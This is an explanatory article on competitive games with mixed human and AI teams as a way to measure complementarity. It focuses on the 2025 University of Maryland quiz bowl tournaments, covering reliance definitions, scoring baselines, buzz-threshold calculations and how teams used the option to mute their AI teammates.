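# Competitive games with mixed human and AI teams as measures of complementarity

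## Games in which people and AI play on the same side

In a mixed-team game, people and AI systems play on the same side and share the result. Researchers use these games to find out whether a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and whether people can tell when to rely on the AI. They can partly answer the first question from the final score, but they need a record of individual decisions to answer the second.

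One such decision came up in June 2025, at a University of Maryland tournament for teams of people and AI systems. The game was quiz bowl, an academic trivia contest in which players may interrupt a question, or "buzz", as soon as they think they know the answer. One question began by describing a figure from an unnamed work, a man with a large head and a "multi-colored top hat". Before the moderator had finished the sentence, an AI player buzzed and answered Willy Wonka, with a stated confidence of 90%. The correct answer was Christ. The AI's human teammates immediately asked to mute it, which barred it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

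*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode and lists the data logged on questions of this kind: who buzzed, how far into the question, whether the answer was right, the points won or lost, and which AIs were muted at the time. The mute is the most useful entry because it gives evidence of the players' trust in the AI without a questionnaire. By muting the AI, the players gave up all its future buzzes, including good ones, and the log shows after which question they did so.

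### The terms

Complementarity means that the team performs better than either the people or the AI would alone. Suppose that on twenty questions the people alone would get 11 right and the AI alone 14. A team that gets 16 shows complementarity, while one that gets 13 shows only uplift, because it beats the people but not the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use the words "synergy" and "human augmentation" for much the same distinction.

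Uplift is easily mistaken for complementarity. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) pointed out that earlier studies had found teams becoming more accurate when the AI explained its suggestions, but only where the AI alone was better than both the person and the best team, so they had found uplift rather than complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of one interaction, relative to one set of data, so it belongs to a particular pairing on a particular task.

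The terms over-reliance and under-reliance apply to single answers. One question in the 2025 tournament asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The human players correctly answered nitrogen. One of their AI teammates answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen. Switching to carbon would have been over-reliance, which means giving up a correct human answer for a wrong AI answer. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong human answer when a correct AI answer is available, as the players would have done if they had started with carbon and kept it after an AI answered nitrogen.

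Appropriate reliance means using the AI's answer only when that is the better choice on the information available. A team with no idea about a history question relies appropriately if it copies an AI that got its last nine history answers right, even if the tenth turns out to be wrong. Many researchers instead define the term by the outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes it as adopting AI advice only when the advice is correct, or when the person can tell correct advice from incorrect. Outcomes are easier to score, but scoring by them penalizes people who chose sensibly and were unlucky.

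Papers use labels differently, so a reader should check the definitions before comparing rates. Campagner and colleagues, for instance, use "beneficial over-reliance" for a person who starts out wrong and moves to the AI's correct answer, which most people would call taking good advice. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, from the Maryland tournament, is loose about what counts as AI misleading people. One of its examples is a question about Bruegel's *Peasant Wedding* to which the answer was bowls. The players were considering pies, and the AIs suggested pies and loaves of bread, so the AIs did not help, but the players had no correct answer to give up.

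An AI's answer can become the team's through delegation or adoption. Delegation means letting the AI act for the team before seeing its answer, as when a team leaves its AI free to buzz on the next question. The Willy Wonka answer hurt a team that had delegated in this way. Adoption means taking an AI's answer after seeing it, as when players with no guess of their own find an AI's suggestion plausible and submit it.

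### The four games

In quiz bowl, a moderator reads a tossup question aloud, with clues that run from hard to easy. In an example from *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019), the first sentence alludes to a librettist who played a part in his own opera's premiere, and the last asks for the Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". Somebody who recognises the librettist can answer *The Magic Flute* several sentences before somebody who knows only the title, so an early correct buzz is evidence of deeper knowledge. On the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, players must wait until the host finishes reading, so fast reflexes matter much more.

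A player who buzzes must answer immediately, without consulting teammates. Under the Maryland rules, a correct answer earns 10 points, while a wrong answer before the end of the question loses the team 5 points and bars all its players from answering that question again. The team that answers the tossup correctly then gets a bonus with three parts on a common theme, each worth 10 points. Teammates may discuss the bonus. A tossup and its bonus are together worth up to 40 points, and a player who buzzes too early risks losing the team's chance at all of them.

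In chess, both players see the whole board and nothing is left to chance. For about twenty years, engines (programs that work out strong moves) running on ordinary computers have been able to beat the best human players. In the team version, called advanced or "centaur" chess, a person consults one or more engines and chooses the moves. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced it to raise the level of play and to show the public how strong players and programs arrive at their moves.

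Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the group tries to lay down each colour in order. Players see every hand except their own. On each turn a player may give a hint, play a card or discard one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Giving a hint uses one of the group's eight tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. Three failed plays end the game with a score of zero. Otherwise the group scores one point for each card it has laid down, up to 25.

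Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints, too few to spell out the colour and number of every card it wants to play, so players also have to infer each other's intentions. If a teammate uses a token to point out a single red card, that card is probably playable, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. Hanabi is purely cooperative, with no opposing side, and the shared score is the only measure of success.

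In poker, the cards are dealt at random, each player sees some that the others cannot, and the players bet in rounds on who has the best hand. A player can fold and lose what they have already put in, or raise the bet in the hope that everybody else folds, so a player with a weak hand sometimes wins. Good decisions lose often enough that a short run of results is weak evidence of skill.

Of these four games, only quiz bowl has a version designed as an experiment on reliance. Kasparov wanted centaur games to produce better chess. Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test of whether AI systems could learn to cooperate, including with partners they had never met, and computer scientists took up poker mainly to build programs that could win at it. The records reflect these different aims. The Maryland quiz bowl organisers write down the human answer before the AI's appears, but the record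 of a centaur game does not normally include the move the person would have chosen without the engine.

### From playing against computers to playing with them

The Maryland tournaments grew out of a decade of matches between people and machines. Jordan Boyd-Graber, a computer scientist there who played quiz bowl at school and university, has worked for nearly 15 years on a question-answering system called QANTA. The name stands for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity" and now covers the competitions too. Rodriguez and colleagues report that QANTA tied with a team of tournament organisers in 2015, beat the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings later that year, lost 145–345 at the national high school championship in 2016, and won 260–215 in 2017 after a redesign.

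People still won some of the time. Human teams finished first in a mixed bracket at the University of Maryland at the end of 2018, according to QANTA's *Competitions* page, and in May 2019 four *Jeopardy!* champions beat the computer 190–160. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) presents the 2019 match as one of the last days of an era in which people could win. The match was an easier test than that suggests, because the champions played against undergraduates' final projects, according to the university's report, *Four Jeopardy! champions competed against CMSC 470 Natural Language Processing Students*.

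By 2026 the outcome was less in doubt. Carroll reports that the computer got about 70% of a recent set of questions right and the human players about 55%. The researchers had turned to teams before the machines won. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) had people play with a computer teammate. The computer showed its guesses and the evidence for them, and the person decided when a guess was good enough to buzz on. They wanted to measure how much different kinds of explanation helped, which they could not have learned from a match between people and computers. Boyd-Graber gave a broader reason in Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* (2025). He wants to "build systems where humans and computers can work together effectively" and to learn when people should trust the computer's answer over their own.

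### The tournaments of June 2025

The first tournament took place in person on 14 June 2025 and the second online a week later. Together they drew 23 players with an average of 3.2 years of competitive experience, several of whom had appeared on national game shows. The players formed nine teams of up to three people, and each team played with two AIs. The teams played 24 games in all, each with 20 tossups and 20 bonuses.

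The 16 AI agents came from an open competition that gave entrants four weeks to build them. Eight were available at each tournament. Some agents put the question to a single language model, while others made up to four calls, for example to draft an answer, check it and set a confidence level. The builders used models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. The agents' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30 to 80%, so it mattered a good deal which two agents a team got.

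Players knew the agents only by nicknames such as RodeRunner and Magicarp and received no figures on past performance, so they had to judge them from what they saw in play. Online, the two opponents drafted agents before each game. At the in-person event, teams drafted before each round, and no two teams could have the same agent in a round. They picked in order from the lowest score to the highest, then in reverse. This order gave weaker teams first choice and kept the games closer, but it also tends to put the best AIs with the weaker humans, which anyone comparing teams has to allow for.

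An AI could buzz by itself on tossups unless its team had muted it, and a muted AI still gave advice on bonuses. On each part of a bonus, the players first agreed on an answer without help, which the organisers recorded but did not score. The players then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence figure and a short explanation, and gave a final answer for points. They could keep their own answer, take an AI's or come up with a new one. Gor and colleagues can therefore compare the same team's answers to the same question before and after it saw the AIs' answers.

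The pool of people was small enough for roles to overlap. The list of prize-winning players on QANTA's results page includes the name of one of the paper's authors and the names of two people whom the paper thanks for writing questions. The overlap may not have affected any result, but a designer who repeats the format would be wise to keep the roles separate. The organisers kept the mixed teams for the next edition. TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* (2026) announced it for 27 and 28 June 2026, with photographs, maps and diagrams among the clues.

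### What a game offers that a laboratory task often lacks

Of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. The choice of participants can change the finding. Feng and Boyd-Graber gave the same computer help to quiz bowl enthusiasts and to crowd workers. The enthusiasts confidently overruled the computer when it was wrong, while the crowd workers buzzed more aggressively with its help but were worse at telling useful help from misleading help. A study of only one group would have missed this difference. The 2025 tournaments have the same limitation, because all their players were experienced.

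Quiz questions also have known right answers, which court rulings and business decisions usually lack. In 2025 two independent judges marked the answers and agreed more than 95% of the time. The players cared about the result, though hardly for the money, since first prize at each tournament was $150 for the whole team. Feng and Boyd-Graber argue that competition pushes players to use whatever help they can get, whereas a volunteer with nothing at stake might ignore the computer.

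The players also find out after every tossup whether the answer was right, so they can change their minds about an AI before the next one. Raees and Papangelis found that few researchers had looked at how reliance on AI develops over time. A tournament lets researchers observe this for a few hours, though not for the weeks or months over which people get used to a tool at work.

Researchers have less control in a competition than in a laboratory, where they can randomly assign people to see the AI's confidence or not. In 2025 every team that reached a bonus saw both the AI's confidence and its explanations. An AI with high confidence may also have written better explanations or had an easier question, and Gor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

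## Deciding what counts as added value: baselines and formulas

Before play starts, the designer of a mixed-team game has to decide whose score to compare with the team's, and in what unit. Let P(H) be the proportion of questions that the people answer correctly alone, P(A) the proportion that the AI answers correctly alone, and P(H+A) the proportion that the team answers correctly. Then:

uplift = P(H+A) − P(H)

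complementarity = P(H+A) − max(P(H), P(A))

Here "max" means the larger of the two scores. A team shows complementarity when the second quantity is above zero.

Suppose there are 100 questions. Working separately, the people and the AI both answer 40 of them correctly, only the people get another 10 right, only the AI gets another 30 right, and neither gets the other 20. The people alone score 50% and the AI alone scores 70%. If the team scores 62%, uplift is +12 points (62 − 50) and complementarity is −8 (62 − 70). The people did better with the AI than without it, but they would have scored 70% by copying all its answers.

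If the players only ever choose between their own answer and the AI's, they can improve on the AI only through the 10 questions that they alone know, and they can lose points on the 30 that only the AI knows. If they keep eight of their own 10 correct answers and accept 24 of the AI's 30, they score 40 + 8 + 24 = 72, two points better than the AI. If they accept only 21 of the 30, they score 69, one point less than if they had copied the AI every time. Campagner and colleagues prove more generally that whether a pair achieves complementarity depends on how well each side corrects the other's errors.

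Oracle selection, the imaginary chooser that always picks a correct answer if any team member has one, would score 80% on these questions. This gives a third measure:

share of available gain = (team − best member) / (oracle selection − best member)

The team that scored 72% gained two of the 10 available points, a share of 20%. The share for the team that scored 62% was −80%. This measure helps compare games with different questions, since a gain of two points is impressive if only three were available. But it becomes unstable when little gain is available, because a few answers can then change it a lot.

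### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, showed that uplift without complementarity is common. They combined 370 effect sizes from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, covering 106 experiments, each with scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. To pool experiments with different scales, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

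On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

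| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Measured by uplift, the AI was more useful for hotel reviews, even though people made the AI's results worse on that task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, but the experiments did not test this hypothesis.

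Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The pattern was the same. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments. People also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

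Most researchers still do not measure the baseline they would need to find complementarity. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) similarly warn that a chess study may show that people improve with a computer's help without showing that the pair beats the computer.

### The bonus scores from 2025

Gor and colleagues did record answers from both sides in the Maryland quiz bowl tournaments. Their accuracies for the bonus questions are:

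| Whose answer | Correct | Lead of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| The humans' first answer | 42.8% | 38.9 points |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% | 22.3 points |
| The better of the two AIs on each question | 77.6% | 4.1 points |
| Anyone correct (oracle selection) | 81.2% | 0.5 points |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% | |

Uplift is 38.9 points. Complementarity is harder to state because each team had two AIs, and the formula has room for only one.

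At least one of the two AIs was right on 77.6% of the questions. Neither AI can have scored higher than that alone, because the figure includes every question it got right. A final score above 77.6% therefore beats both. This is a harsher test than the formula requires, because the players could not know in advance which AI to follow on each question. A fairer baseline is the score of the AI that did better over the whole set, which must lie between the average of the two, 59.4%, and 77.6%. On these pooled figures, complementarity was therefore between 4.1 and 22.3 points.

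That is a good result, and a surprising one given the meta-analyses, since the AIs were stronger than the people. One likely reason is that the organisers asked for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, so the gain might be smaller on other questions. Beating the two drafted AIs is also easier than beating the best AI in the tournament. The strongest of the 16 agents got about 80% of the questions right, so a team that copied it might have come close to 81.7%.

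The share of available gain is (81.7 − 77.6) / (81.2 − 77.6), or 114%. With the randomly picked AI as the baseline, it is 102%. The share can exceed 100% because oracle selection can only choose among the answers first given, whereas the Maryland players could come up with a new one. For example, an AI might guess wrongly but mention the right answer in its explanation. Or one player might know the answer but fail to persuade the others until the AIs' answers appeared. The organisers would have counted the humans as wrong at first in that case, because they logged only the answer the humans agreed on.

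The final answers beat oracle selection by only half a percentage point, or about seven of the 1,440 bonus answers that Gor and colleagues report. (Their breakdown of reliance errors adds up to 1,664 answers, which would make it eight.) In the conference version of the paper, Gor and colleagues report slightly different accuracies of 77.5% for the better AI on each question, 80.5% for anyone correct and 81.4% for the final answer. Each is within 0.7 points of the figure in the table, yet the share of available gain rises from 114% to 130%. Because the available gain is so small, the difference in points is the safer figure to quote.

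### Problems with the baselines

The human players earned no points for their first answer and knew that two AI answers were coming, so they had little reason to try hard. In about half of all cases they had no answer or were not confident in the one they gave, which could reflect hard questions, low effort or both.

Low effort on the first answer would make uplift look larger than it was. It matters much less for complementarity, because the humans would have had to score almost 17 points higher to match even a randomly picked AI. A designer could fix the problem by awarding points for the first answer on some bonus parts, chosen at random and announced only after the players have answered.

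The final answer also came after a second discussion. Gor and colleagues write that recording the human answer first isolates the causal effect of the AI. This would be true if a team without AI always repeated its first answer, but people sometimes correct themselves when they think again, and no team in 2025 got a second look without AI. The extra time may therefore explain some of the uplift and some of the new answers that took the teams past oracle selection. An organiser could measure its effect by hiding the AIs' answers on a random selection of bonus parts and still asking the players to discuss the question again.

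Scoring also creates a problem for the AI baseline. Human judges marked the players' answers, but the organisers used a program called PEDANTS to mark the AIs'. According to *PEDANTS* (2024), the program agrees well with human judges when an answer is an alias or has more or less detail than the official one, but is weak on dates and on answers that include irrelevant information. Suppose an AI gives the right date in a form that the program rejects, and the players then adopt it and the judges accept it. The log will contain a correct final answer to a question for which no initial answer was marked correct.

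Gor and colleagues report that teams reached the correct answer in "5.5% of cases where neither humans nor AI were initially right". Some of these may be scoring errors of this kind, and how much they matter depends on how one reads the sentence:

- If it means 5.5% of all answers, scoring errors could in principle wipe out the teams' lead over the AIs. If every case were an AI answer wrongly marked as incorrect, the true figure for the better AI on each question would be 83.1%, which is above the teams' 81.7%. About three quarters of the cases would have to be errors for the 4.1-point lead to disappear.
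- If it means 5.5% of the answers on which nobody was right at first, the cases make up only about 1% of all answers, and correcting them would leave most of the lead intact.

The program may also have accepted some wrong AI answers, which would make the baseline too high and the lead too small. Errors in one direction seem unlikely to be common enough to remove the whole lead, but even a few could remove the half-point excess over oracle selection. The simplest remedy is to have the same judges mark every answer without knowing who gave it.

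Finally, these accuracies are averages over nine teams, and an average can show complementarity when no single team does. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), which had people manage stock in a computer game with AI advice, explains how. For example, an AI might score 70, and two players might score 50 and 80 alone. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 70 and 80. Their average of 75 beats both the AI's 70 and the players' solo average of 65, but neither player-AI pair beats its better member.

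In Maryland, however, at least one team must have shown complementarity, provided the scoring is right to within half a point. A team's best member can never score more than oracle selection would for that team, so if no team had beaten its best member, the average final score could not have exceeded 81.2%, as it did. A designer can avoid having to infer this by calculating complementarity for each team separately and publishing all the results.

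### Choosing the unit

The formulas work with points, games won or ratings as well as with accuracy, but the answer may change. Wrong answers cost nothing on a bonus, so for a given set of questions accuracy and points agree. On tossups they can diverge because of the 5-point penalty for a wrong early answer, as in these invented results for 20 tossups:

| | Right | Wrong (early) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
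| People alone | 8 | 1 | 75 |
| AI alone | 12 | 2 | 110 |
| Team | 13 | 6 | 100 |

Counted in correct answers, complementarity is +1. Counted in points it is −10, because the team buzzed too freely.

Ranking teams by games won can also give a different order. A team that wins three games by 10 points and loses the fourth by 100 has a better record than a team that does the reverse, but a worse points total. A chess-style rating accounts for opponents' strength as well as results, so a team with two wins over strong opponents may be rated above one with three wins over weak ones. Wins also provide less data: the Maryland organisers got over a thousand bonus answers from 24 games but only 24 results, which is not much for detecting an effect of a few percentage points.

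A one-point gain in accuracy halves the number of errors when it starts from 98%, but cuts it by only 2% when it starts from 50%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rescaling scores near the maximum, and weighting errors by their severity where a rare mistake could do serious harm.

Help from an AI also takes time. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes subtracting the cost of working together from the gain:

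net gain = gain − λ × cost

The number λ is the smallest gain per unit of cost that the organiser considers worthwhile. Suppose a quiz organiser wants at least 0.1 percentage points of accuracy for each extra second per question. A gain of 4.1 points is worth having if reading and discussing the AIs' answers takes 20 seconds, but not if it takes 45. Organisers may reasonably choose different values of λ, so they need to publish theirs with the result.

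The organiser should also choose the unit before the tournament, because afterwards it would be easy to pick whichever of the four puts the team ahead.

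## Letting the AI buzz: delegation rules in quiz bowl

The people and AIs on a team share one buzz per tossup, a rule that QANTA's *Rules Overview* keeps for 2026, so an AI that is free to buzz can lock its team out with a wrong answer. Before delegating, players need some idea of how often the AI will be right when it buzzes and how often it must be right to justify the risk.

### How sure a player has to be

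A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong early one loses 5, so an early buzz gains 10p − 5(1 − p) points on average, where p is the chance that the answer is right. This is positive when p is above one third. QANTA's *Human Rules* for 2026 give players the same rough figure.

The one-third rule leaves out the bonus and the opponents. Let B be the number of points a team expects from a bonus, and q the chance that the opponents answer correctly after a wrong buzz has locked the team out. A right buzz is then worth 10 + B. A wrong buzz costs 5 points and also gives the opponents q(10 + B) on average, assuming they do equally well on bonuses. Let W be the lead that the team could expect to gain on this question by not buzzing yet. Buzzing pays when

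p(10 + B) − (1 − p)[5 + q(10 + B)] > W

which is the same as

p > [5 + q(10 + B) + W] / [15 + B + q(10 + B)]

With B = 15, q = 0.6 and waiting worth nothing (W = 0), the threshold is 20/45, or about 0.44:

| What the team takes into account | Right buzz | Wrong buzz | Buzz if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossup points only | +10 | −5 | 0.33 |
| Also a bonus worth 15 points | +25 | −5 | 0.17 |
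| Also a 60% chance that the opponents score after a lockout | +25 | −20 | 0.44 |

The bonus makes buzzing more attractive, but the opponents reduce its appeal because a wrong buzz leaves the question to them. A wrong buzz leaves a team 20 points worse off, of which 15 come from giving the other side that chance and 5 from the penalty in the rules.

A bonus value of 15 is fairly low. In Quizbowl Stats' *Scarlet Houseknight at Online* (2026), a table of results from an April tournament, six of the teams averaged between 14 and 22 points per bonus. The mixed teams in Maryland got 81.7% of bonus parts right in 2025, or 24.5 points per bonus. Raising B from 15 to 24.5 only lowers the threshold from 0.44 to 0.43. The opponents' strength has a larger effect. With B = 15, the threshold is 0.33 if q is 0.3 and 0.52 if q is 0.9.

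Waiting is often worth something because the clues get easier. Suppose that after one more clue a team would be 80% sure, but there is a 30% chance that the opponents answer correctly first. The team then has a 70% chance of making a buzz worth an average of 16 points (25 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.2), and a 30% chance of falling 25 points behind. That makes W = 3.7 and raises the threshold to 0.53. Against faster opponents, with a 60% chance of answering correctly first, W falls to −8.6 and the team should buzz once it is 25% sure.

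Waiting is worth even more when the opponents are likely to buzz and answer wrongly, since they then lose 5 points and leave the question to the team. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that an ideal player would exploit this, although their own system ignored the opponents. Under the 2026 rules, a team whose opponents are locked out loses nothing by answering wrongly, so it should hear the whole question and then answer, however unsure it is.

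The formula maximises average points, but QANTA ranks human teams by games won. A team 30 points behind with one tossup left should therefore take a risk that would be foolish at the start of the game.

In all these cases, p is the real chance of being right, which can be far from the confidence an AI reports. Rodriguez and colleagues tried having their system buzz as soon as its confidence in its top guess passed a fixed level, but it buzzed much too early because that confidence was often too high. A program that also tracked how the guesses changed from word to word did much better. If the top guess jumps from a diamond to a dinosaur, it is probably wrong, however high its confidence.

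AI developers may also be tuning their systems to the wrong buzz threshold. In 2025, the leaderboard gave an AI 1 point for a correct buzz and subtracted half a point for a wrong one, according to a QANTA metrics manual. These are the tossup points divided by ten, so an AI tuned to them would buzz at 0.33 confidence when its team might need it to wait for 0.44.

The 2026 scoring encourages early answers even more. Under QANTA's *Computer Rules*, a system earns 10 points for a correct answer, up to 3 more for being early, and another 2 for answering at the first opportunity. The rules list no deduction for a wrong answer. A system that is 40% sure in the first quarter of a question and would be 50% sure by the last quarter scores 5.2 points on average by answering early and 5.0 by waiting. With B = 15 and q = 0.6, its human teammates lose 2 points on average from the early buzz, but gain 2.5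 from the late one if the opponents stay silent.

### Who decides when to buzz

A designer can leave the timing of an AI's buzz to the AI, give it to a person, or let the team bar the AI from buzzing. The 2025 rules had two of these arrangements and the 2026 rules have all three:

| Arrangement | Used in | What the players seem to believe if they choose it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buzzes alone | 2025, 2026 | Its buzzes will gain more than the team would by waiting |
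| A player buzzes for the AI | 2026 | It knows useful answers but buzzes at the wrong moments |
| The team mutes the AI | 2025, 2026 | Its buzzes will cost more than they gain |

In 2025, a team could mute an AI before the game or between questions. The team might have muted it for knowing too little or for buzzing too soon, and the log does not distinguish between these reasons.

The 2026 rules separate them better. A player decides when to buzz for the AI, and the AI then supplies the answer. Players may watch the AI's confidence while the moderator reads, but the rules do not provide for showing them its answer, so this is still delegation. The confidence at which they buzz is also informative. If players buzz for an AI at 80% but not at 60%, they may think it is overconfident, or they may expect to get the answer themselves. An organiser could tell these apart by having the player write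 down a guess after buzzing and before hearing the AI's answer.

The 2025 rules give more information about the timing of delegation decisions. In 2026 a team chooses a mode before the game and may change it once, at half-time, when it can also unmute an AI. The captain can still have an AI muted between questions, but under the rules this is a "once per game" muting, so a captain who leaves an AI on after a bad buzz may be saving the mute for later. In 2025 a team could react after every question, though it could not reverse its decision.

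In both years the AI buzzed on its own by default, so some teams may have left that setting on without thinking. Muting an AI before its first buzz is clear evidence of what a team expected from it, but muting it before the nineteenth question is much weaker evidence because little is at stake by then. Organisers could remove the default by making every team choose a mode before it plays.

### Earlier experiments with people and machines at the buzzer

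In the experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, players saw the computer's guesses before they buzzed. This is adoption rather than delegation, though under the time pressure of a tossup. The computer searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for text similar to the question and updated its guesses every four words. Players saw random combinations of three kinds of help: the top guesses with their scores, the matching passages, and highlighting on the words that produced the match.

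Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed 1,983 answers from 30 quiz bowl enthusiasts and 600 from 30 crowd workers. Without AI help, the crowd workers buzzed much later than the enthusiasts. With it, they buzzed at about the same point but were still less accurate. The enthusiasts did not become significantly more aggressive with help, but they got more answers right earlier. On a question about Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*, three enthusiasts who saw the matching passage answered correctly before the halfway point. Among those who did not see it, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through.

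Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the crowd workers trusted the computer too much. However, the enthusiasts played against each other, while the crowd workers had no opponents and so gained no points by buzzing early. Their early buzzes were bad play, but some workers may only have wanted to finish their 20 questions sooner, which would look the same in the data as trusting the computer too much. The enthusiasts also made mistakes. Three of them rejected the computer's correct guess of Copernicus, perhaps because the supporting passage was worded differently from the question and contained a confusing "not".

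In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models time their own buzzes. They ran 93 matches with 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. In 55 of the matches, a human team played a model. Before the matches, the researchers computed each model's guess and confidence after every clue. The model buzzed when its confidence passed a preset level.

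People were better calibrated than the models, meaning their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. For most of a question, the best models were more accurate than all but the top quarter of human players, yet human teams typically had a better balance of right to wrong buzzes. When people had the right answer in mind, they buzzed more than half the time on most questions, while the models did so less than 45% of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made many more wrong buzzes than people did, especially early on. One player found the models "quite bad at gauging how well they knew something".

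To measure this clue by clue, Sung and colleagues devised a score for each question:

CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c)

Here c is the model's confidence between 0 and 1, g is +1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and h is the proportion of human teams that have already answered correctly. The function r rescales the average to between 0 and 1, and a lower CalScore is better. The factor (1 − h) gives more weight to clues where few people know the answer, because that is when people find a confident wrong guess hardest to spot.

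Suppose a model is 90% confident in a wrong guess at the first of two clues, when no human team has answered. At the second clue, it is 60% confident in the right answer, and half the teams have answered correctly. The average is (−0.9 + 0.3)/2 = −0.3, which a linear rescaling converts to a CalScore of 0.65. If the model had been only 20% confident in its wrong guess, the CalScore would have been about 0.48.

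When the models stated their confidence in words, GPT-4 scored 0.588, GPT-4o 0.604 and Mistral 0.881. If the rescaling is linear, all three did worse than a model that always reported zero confidence, which would score 0.5. Anyone who reuses the measure should check how h is calculated, because Sung and colleagues describe it in two ways. In one place it is the share of people who have answered correctly, but in another they divide correct buzzes by all human buzzes so far, which would make h equal to 1 after a single correct buzz.

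The questions were also unusually hard for the models. Writers saw guesses from an older model, GPT-3.5, as they worked. Sung and colleagues told them to keep it wrong until at least the second-last sentence and encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. They then used older, ordinary questions to set the threshold at which each model buzzed, so the models would probably have timed their buzzes better on a normal set. The figure for how often people buzz when they are right comes from only 15 players, who had to enter a guess after every clue.

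A poorly calibrated AI could still win games. QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition* page, which gives results from the same series of matches, reports that GPT-4o won all four of its games at the MIT site. An AI can know enough to win while making wrong buzzes that a human teammate would want to prevent, and the following year's rules let teammates do so.

### What teams did with the mute button

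In the 2025 tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that 20.0% of human buzzes and 29.4% of AI buzzes were wrong. The tossup agent in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) did only slightly better than the 2025 AIs, on different questions, with 27.5% of its buzzes wrong. It led the 2026 leaderboard when the organisers evaluated it, and it ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an old model by then.

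An AI that is right 70.6% of the time is well above the 0.44 threshold. With B = 15 and q = 0.6, its average buzz is worth nearly 12 points, compared with 16 for the average human buzz. Muting such an AI makes sense only if the team expects to do better by waiting, so muting would suit a team much stronger than its opponents. But the 70.6% figure is an average across very different AIs and topics. If it leaves out the buzzes that muted AIs would have made, it probably also overstates the AIs' accuracy.

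An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Teams muted their AIs up to 30% more on topics that were hard for the AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history.

Eight of the nine teams scored more tossup points per game by muting their AIs than Gor and colleagues estimate they would have scored with the AIs active throughout. Those eight captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect hindsight. The ninth, a strong human team, muted too readily and lost points that its AIs would have won.

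To make these estimates, Gor and colleagues looked at the 20 times in each game when a team could have muted an AI, and calculated how muting or not muting it would have changed the team's tossup score. They compared the team's choices with those of an imaginary team that knew every question and every AI buzz in advance. Some of these calculations are easy. For example, if a muted AI would have buzzed early with the right answer, the team missed out on 10 points.

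The effect of muting an AI that buzzed early and was wrong is harder to estimate. The team would have saved 5 points, but nobody knows whether one of its players would then have answered correctly. If Gor and colleagues counted only the 5 points, they undervalued muting for strong teams. The players might also have buzzed at different moments if they had known that the AI could not buzz.

The estimate also leaves out bonuses, which can change which AIs seem worth muting. An AI that is right 40% of the time gains its team 1 tossup point per buzz, but with B = 15 and q = 0.6, it loses 2 points per buzz once the estimate includes bonuses and the opponents' points. The error can also go the other way. If the estimate includes the opponents' tossup points but no bonuses, the threshold is 0.52, and an AI that is right 48% of the time seems worth muting when it is worth keeping.

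### Whether late muting shows over-reliance

Only 9% of mutings came at the best time in hindsight, while 73% came later and 18% earlier. Gor and colleagues interpret late muting as over-reliance and early muting as under-reliance, and they consider under-reliance rarer but more severe. These terms fit only loosely, because on a tossup there is usually no record of a correct human answer that the team gave up for the AI's.

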